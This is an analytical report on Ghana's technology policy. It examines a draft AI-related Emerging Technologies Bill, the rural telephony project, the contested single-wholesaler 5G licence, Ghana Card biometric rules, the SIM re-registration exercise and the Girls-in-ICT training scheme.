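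| Consumers | Clear warnings and labels; informed consent | Ghana Standards Authority, Food and Drugs Authority, sector regulators |
| Risk | Measures to identify and reduce risks to human rights | Cyber Security Authority |
| Human oversight | Human "intervention, interface or review" where a decision substantially affects rights | Ministry or regulator for the sector |
| False information | Systems must not spread it | NCA and three others |

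"Evidently intended" is necessary because the numbers in the enforcement section are off by one throughout. Read literally, the section would put the Electoral Commission in charge of the agency's annual reports and the environmental regulator in charge of computer security. The numbering is easy to fix, but other problems are more fundamental.

The draft's rule on human oversight comes closest to Owusu-Ekuful's 2024 principle, and it names health, policing, employment and elections as areas where it applies. But it allows "interface" as a weaker alternative to "review", so a company might argue that showing the result to a clerk on a screen was enough. The ban on false information, by contrast, is too broad. Every chatbot sometimes gets facts wrong, and the draft makes no exception for unintentional errors, so almost any chatbot would break the law.

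The draft also leaves Iddrisu's question about liability unanswered. People could go to the High Court over a breach, which is an advance. But most of the principles place duties on "systems", which cannot pay damages, and the draft does not specify whether the developer, the seller or the user would be responsible when a system went wrong. It provides for administrative penalties but creates no criminal offence.

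Those penalties run from 1,000 to 5,000 penalty units, or 12,000 to 60,000 cedis at the rate implied by B&P Associates' figures. The maximum, roughly $6,000 at mid-2025 exchange rates, is half of what the owner of critical infrastructure can be fined for failing to report a cyberattack. A multinational would barely notice a fine of that size, but even the minimum could be ruinous for a group of students in Tamale.

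The bill may also overlap with other legislation. Unnamed analysts cited in News Ghana's *Ghana Faces Regulatory Coordination Challenges in AI Framework* warned that three pieces of legislation could give different agencies power over the same AI system. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Act would let the Cyber Security Authority certify AI systems, while changes to the data protection law would also cover AI. The Responsible AI Authority in the 2025–2035 strategy would add another agency.

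The analysts gave an example of how the laws might clash. To check whether loan software discriminates against women or an ethnic group, a developer needs to know applicants' sex and ethnicity. The new bill would forbid the discrimination, but the current Data Protection Act makes it legally risky to process the data needed to find it. The analysts recommended a narrow exception for bias testing, as in the European Union's AI Act. They also wanted the government to name one lead regulator, which seems more urgent because a developer can work with strict rules more easily than with three agencies that disagree.

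Progress on the bill has been slow. In November 2025 George said it was under review and would reach parliament "hopefully next year" (Appiah, 2025, *Gov't to lay Emerging Technologies Bill before Parliament in 2026*). In late February 2026 he said it was still being developed, and announced a separate Data Protection Bill to cover AI and automated decisions (Marfo, 2026, *Govt to introduce new Data Protection Bill to regulate AI*). At the strategy's launch in April 2026, the speaker of parliament, Alban Bagbin, said lawmakers were ready to pass the necessary laws (GhanaWeb, 2026).

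By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Emerging Technologies Bill had reached them. The data protection law apparently hadn't changed either. Six MPs had just proposed amending the 2012 Act to require parliament's approval before medical data could leave the country, according to The New Statesman's *Ghanaian MPs propose bill to restrict medical data transfers* (2026). They acted after the president turned down a $109 million American health aid package over data concerns.

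## What did she do about networks, digital identity and skills?

At the launch of the readiness assessment in September 2024, Owusu-Ekuful warned that without better digital infrastructure "we risk leaving many behind" as AI spread, according to Ghana's Ministry of Communications. She had been responsible for that infrastructure for more than seven years. Her ministry put up about a thousand rural masts and linked nearly 29 million SIM cards to identity cards, but the 5G network she launched had no customers when she left office. Another programme trained schoolgirls in digital skills.

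### Rural masts

Mobile operators have little reason to build in a village with few customers. Under the Ghana Rural Telephony and Digital Inclusion Project, the government would borrow the money, the Chinese company Huawei would build 2,016 sites, and operators would lease them. According to Owusu-Ekuful's official biography in the Catholic Relief Services handout, the project is worth €155 million and all service providers can roam on it, so customers of any network can use the same mast.

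The sites were to serve 3.4 million people, according to Ecofin Agency's *Huawei plans 2,000 new rural telecom sites in Ghana*. That is about 1,700 people per mast, compared with 3,000 for each of the 400 rural sites Ghana already had, so the cost of a mast mattered a great deal. At the launch, President Akufo-Addo said that Huawei's rural design cost about half as much as a conventional site. He credited "incessant pressure" from Owusu-Ekuful for its development, according to *Rural Telephony and Digital Inclusion Project launched* by GIFEC, the state fund that ran the project. She may well have pressed for it, but Huawei also had an interest in developing a cheap mast that it could sell elsewhere.

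Akufo-Addo said all €155 million came from the Export-Import Bank of China. AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending, records a loan of €140.8 million, signed in May 2020 at about 2.6% interest. Ghana may have paid the difference. Even the larger figure is only about €46 for each person the masts were meant to reach.

The main criticism is that the work ran late. MyJoyOnline reported that the project was supposed to raise mobile coverage from 83% to 95% by September 2021, less than a year after work began. In *Ghana Installs 1,010 Rural Telephony Sites as Part of China-Backed Project*, an undated China-Global South Project report, Owusu-Ekuful said 618 sites were working, less than a third of the number planned. Almost 400 more were standing but not yet fully operating. She said the rest were on schedule to work within several years, so the schedule must have changed. The final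 total may be much higher.

Coverage is also a weak measure of whether people can use AI. A basic 2G mast, the kind the 2027 budget proposes to upgrade, lets a farmer phone a clinic but is far too slow for most online services.

### One company for 5G

In August 2023 Owusu-Ekuful told an internet conference in Accra that Ghana would not auction 5G spectrum, the radio frequencies that 5G networks use. One company would build a shared network, and every operator would sell service over it. The Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation reported that she hoped to reach about 80% of the population.

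Her reason for not auctioning 5G was what had happened with 4G. In a 2024 interview on Citi FM, an Accra radio station, she said the government had sold spectrum to local broadband companies and promised them exclusivity, then auctioned 4G to the big operators anyway. At the price the government set, "it was only MTN that could buy it", and MTN cornered the market for fast data (Graphic Online's *Communication Minister on why Ghana's 5G network was not auctioned*). She made the same argument to parliament, according to Business & Financial Times' *Gov’t opens up 5G spectrum for all telcos*.

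She also said that 4G had reached only 15% penetration since 2015, according to MyJoyOnline. The figure probably measures use, because her ministry's AI strategy put 4G coverage far higher, especially in towns. If so, many Ghanaians had a 4G signal but did not use it. A shared network might help by lowering prices, but it would not help people whose phones were too old for 4G.

There is a good case for sharing networks, because one set of masts in a district costs less than three, and a wholesaler with no retail customers has less reason to favour one operator over another. But her account of the 4G sale is an argument against the way that auction was designed. The government could have limited how much spectrum MTN could buy, or charged its smaller rivals less.

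The new company, Next-Gen InfraCo, would launch 5G within six months and have 4,400 sites by 2028, according to the Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation's *Government launches Next-Gen InfraCo for 5G deployment in Ghana* (2024). The state was to own it together with two technology companies, Ascend Digital and K-NET, all the mobile operators, and any suppliers or other investors that chose to join. The ministry did not say how large each stake would be. The licence ran for 15 years, and for the first ten no other company could build a 5G network, though others could still build 4G.

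### Objections to the award

The investigative journalist Manasseh Azure Awuni pointed out that the company was a week old when President Akufo-Addo approved the arrangement, and criticised the lack of competitive bidding, Citi Newsroom reported. A hostile opinion article on Citi Newsroom sets out the dates:

- On 16 August 2023 the founders incorporated the company, and the president gave his approval on the 22nd.
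- On 11 March 2024 Owusu-Ekuful wrote to the NCA, telling it to conclude the licensing and reminding it not to hold an auction or tender.
- On 23 April the company formally applied, and on the 29th the NCA sent it the main terms.
- On 13 May the NCA granted the exclusive rights, for an initial payment of $6.25 million and the rest of the fee over nine and a half years.

The article argues that the NCA's board cannot have considered a change of this size properly in four working days. That is hard to dispute, although the minister had already made the important decision. In a statement signed by Cassiel Ato Forson on 3 June 2024, the opposition's MPs accused the government of giving away the spectrum "for a pittance".

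Owusu-Ekuful confirmed the company's age but said it was irrelevant. Once the government had chosen a neutral network, she said, "there is no existing neutral infrastructure company that can deliver it", so someone had to form one (*NDC Caucus in Parliament kicks against opaque Next Gen Infraco 5G deal*). This explains why the company was new, but not why the government chose these promoters, since it could have invited several groups to propose a new company and picked the best offer. She responded to the complaint that she had shut out MTN by telling Citi FM on 24 June that every operator could take shares, "all of them, including MTN", according to MyJoyOnline.

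### What became of the 5G licence

The ceremonial launch took place on 1 November 2024. Owusu-Ekuful said the network was ready, and that customers should question any operator not offering 5G by December. The network was not ready, and eight months later Dowuona (2025), in *Why we missed the June deadline for 5G rollout*, counted at most 22 sites. The NCA had authorised 50 SIM cards for testing but had not yet let any operator connect. Ghana's tower companies were also wary because the two smaller operators, AT Ghana and Telecel, already owed them a lot of money. Dowuona, who supports the shared model, mainly blames slow regulators.

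MTN was a bigger problem. It had almost 80% of the mobile data market but had not applied to connect by September 2025, and it was not required to. Its chief executive in Ghana said that only about one million of its 28 million customers had 5G-capable devices, according to Ghana Business News' *MTN’s confusing 5G stance and what it means for Ghana’s digital future*. But the article notes that MTN had lobbied for its own 5G licence in 2021, when even fewer customers would have had such devices. MTN may have preferred to wait for a network it could control. Without MTN, Next-Gen InfraCo's only likely customers were two operators that struggled to pay their bills.

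As minister, George at first kept the policy, which his own party had also supported. He gave Next-Gen Infraco until the end of 2025 to roll out 5G service (Commey, 2025, *Government gives Next-Gen final deadline to roll out 5G service*). By March 2026 the company had 49 5G sites, 43 of them in Greater Accra, and was behind on its licence fee, according to the National Communications Authority's *NCA Issues Notice of Proposed Licence Amendment to Next-Gen Infraco (NGIC)* (2026). George said this "does not qualify as a rollout", since Greater Accra alone had more than 1,600 mobile sites (NorvanReports, *Communications Minister Describes NGIC’s 5G Rollout Claim as Misleading, Cites Licence Default*). The licence required 350 sites by its third anniversary, in 2027, so the company had broken its payment terms but had not yet missed that target.

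The National Communications Authority (NCA) ended Next-Gen InfraCo's exclusivity on 15 July 2026, over the company's objections. The company kept its licence and spectrum, according to the NCA's *NCA Amends Wholesale 5G Licence of NGIC in the Public Interest* (2026). Owusu-Ekuful had criticised an earlier government for promising companies exclusivity and then opening the market, and the same had now happened with the exclusivity promised under her own government.

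*Ghana strips NGIC of its 5G wholesale monopoly* (tech.africa, 2026) points out that if only one company is allowed to build the network and it falls behind, everyone has to wait. Rwanda had a similar experience with 4G. Its use rose steeply after the country abandoned a single wholesale network in late 2022, according to the GSMA's *Abandoning its single wholesale network unlocks significant connectivity growth for Rwanda*. The GSMA is the mobile operators' trade body, and its members would rather own networks than rent them, but the timing supports its case.

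The spectrum sale that followed in Ghana partly vindicated Owusu-Ekuful, who had predicted that an auction would favour MTN. MTN was the only qualified bidder for the 700 MHz band, which is especially useful in the countryside because low frequencies travel further. The fees listed in Graphic Online's *See the mobile networks that will have 5G* (2026) put MTN's share at about $200 million of the $240 million that George said the government had raised.

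George wants to address MTN's dominance through regulation. Before the sale, he said that operators would have to let each other's customers roam on their 5G networks, and that they would all launch at the same time so that none got a head start. These rules might achieve much of what Owusu-Ekuful wanted without depending on one builder, but they haven't been tried yet. On 24 November 2026, George told parliament that Ghana had still not seen "one 5G signal" and promised service by early 2027.

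### The Ghana Card

The Ghana Card, the national biometric identity card, gives each holder a personal number. If a tax office, a hospital and a phone company all record that number, they can match their files on the same person even when each spells the name differently. A common number would make it much easier to build the "national data market" that the ministry's official described to the UN panel in 2022. It would also make it much easier to build a detailed profile of any citizen, and a mistake in one database could spread to the others.

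Linking records is safe only if the person presenting the Ghana Card is its owner. New regulations require a biometric check and ban checking identity by photocopy or by looking at the photograph, according to NewsGhana's *Ghana Card Now Requires Biometric Verification*. The National Identification Authority, which issues the cards, announced on 2 November 2026 that it was starting enforcement, with fines of up to 2,000 penalty units, or 24,000 cedis (Ghanaian Times' *NIA begins enforcement of Ghana Card biometric verification rules* (2026)).

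### SIM re-registration

Owusu-Ekuful's largest identity project was to link every SIM card to a Ghana Card. Its purpose was to reduce fraud through mobile accounts, as Yakohene (2023), in *Over 9 million SIM cards across the country deactivated by TeleComs*, reported. A swindler is easier to trace if the number belongs to a known person. Afriwise's *NCA announces punitive measures for unregistered SIM cards* lists three steps:

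1. Get a Ghana Card from the National Identification Authority.
2. Link the card's number to the SIM by dialling a short code.
3. Take the card to the mobile operator's office, where staff capture biometric data.

The ministry expected the exercise to take six months. It took 20.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 October 2021 | Registration opens |
| 31 July 2022 | Deadline, after earlier extensions; the government moves it to 30 September |
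| 5 September 2022 | Penalties due to begin; operators soon halt the barring of calls |
| 30 September 2022 | Deadline; people who have started the process get until 31 October |
| 20 November 2022 | Date for cutting off data on half-registered SIMs |
| 30 November 2022 | Date for deactivating them completely |
| 31 May 2023 | Final deadline; operators block about 9 million SIMs |

In the autumn of 2022 the ministry said that people had linked 28.96 million of the 42.75 million SIMs issued, but had completed the last step for only 18.93 million, Citi Newsroom reported. About 10 million SIMs had therefore completed the second step but not the third.

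The public caused some of the delay. In the month after the July extension, the number of people visiting operators' offices fell by 98%, according to Citi Newsroom. After so many extensions, people had good reason to expect another. But the state was also threatening to cut off the phones of people it had not managed to give a Ghana Card. About two million people aged 15 and over still had none, and Kenneth Attafuah, the head of the identification authority, said that registering them in time was "technically physically impossible".

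Owusu-Ekuful first replied in a November 2022 statement, promising measures for people who "genuinely do not have Ghana cards" but insisting that nobody could register with someone else's card (Radio Univers, *Unlinked Sim cards to be deactivated on 30th November 2022*). After the final deadline, she told parliament that most of those affected had not finished the second stage (Togoh, *Take steps to register your SIM cards or forfeit your access*). Those people had probably already linked a card, so her second reply is a fair answer in their case, but it doesn't address the others. *SIM card deactivation* (MyJoyOnline) reports that hundreds of people crowded the identification authority's offices in Kumasi, Ghana's second city, after the blocking began, and that most were registering a SIM for the first time.

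The nine million blocked SIMs probably belonged to fewer than nine million people, since many Ghanaians have more than one. Losing an only number was serious because it could also cut off mobile money, which many people use instead of a bank account. According to MyJoyOnline, the industry's trade association said before one of the deadlines that the Bank of Ghana would secure the money in blocked accounts so that owners could reclaim it, and that people with legitimate claims could ask the NCA to spare their numbers.

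The legal objections began before the mass blocking. An activist group, the People's Project, sued over the September 2022 deadline, and the think tank IMANI considered a suit on the grounds that the state could not interfere in contracts between operators and customers (Biometric Update's *Ghana pauses early block on mobile subscribers*). The opposition National Democratic Congress said the restrictions were unlawful. According to Newscenta, the NCA's case rests on regulations that forbid operators to activate a SIM unless the subscriber follows the NCA's registration directives. Those regulations clearly cover new SIMs, but IMANI objected to the bigger step of cutting off SIMs that customers had used for years. The lawsuit did not prevent the blocking in 2023. Public anger had a more immediate effect. The NCA withdrew its order to bar calls in September 2022 after a backlash, according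 to unnamed sources cited by Citi Newsroom (2022).

The third step also carried a privacy risk because it put mobile operators in charge of collecting biometric data from millions of customers. People can't change their fingerprints the way they can change a stolen password, so a leak would do lasting damage.

In June 2026 George announced another SIM registration, to begin by the end of the year. He presented it as part of a wider effort to strengthen digital identity systems (*SIM reregistration exercise to begin by end of 2026* (2026)). His party had opposed the penalties in 2022, and he will have to persuade people who queued last time to register again. He would have a better case if the government first published figures on whether the earlier exercise had reduced fraud.

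### Girls-in-ICT

At the 2024 launch, Owusu-Ekuful also said she wanted to prepare young people for AI by teaching them about it. Her best-known training scheme, Girls-in-ICT, was for schoolgirls. The biography in the Catholic Relief Services handout credits her with an initiative to train 5,000 girls a year in basic school, which in Ghana ends at about 15. That figure is a target, and the number who completed the training may have been different. Even if the programme met the target every year for a decade, it would train 50,000 girls, or 5% of the 2023–2033 strategy's target of a million young people.

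George kept the programme. In a 2025 speech that his deputy, Mohammed Adam Sukparu, read for him in Accra, he said it had trained 1,000 girls that year towards a target of 3,000, according to the Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations. These figures do not necessarily show a cut from 5,000, because the 1,000 was counted partway through the year's work and the 3,000 is a target.

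It is too early to judge what the training has done for women in AI. A girl who took part at 13 in 2024 is unlikely to finish a degree before about 2033. The ministry could get earlier evidence by checking whether the girls choose science and computing more often than similar classmates who did not take the course.
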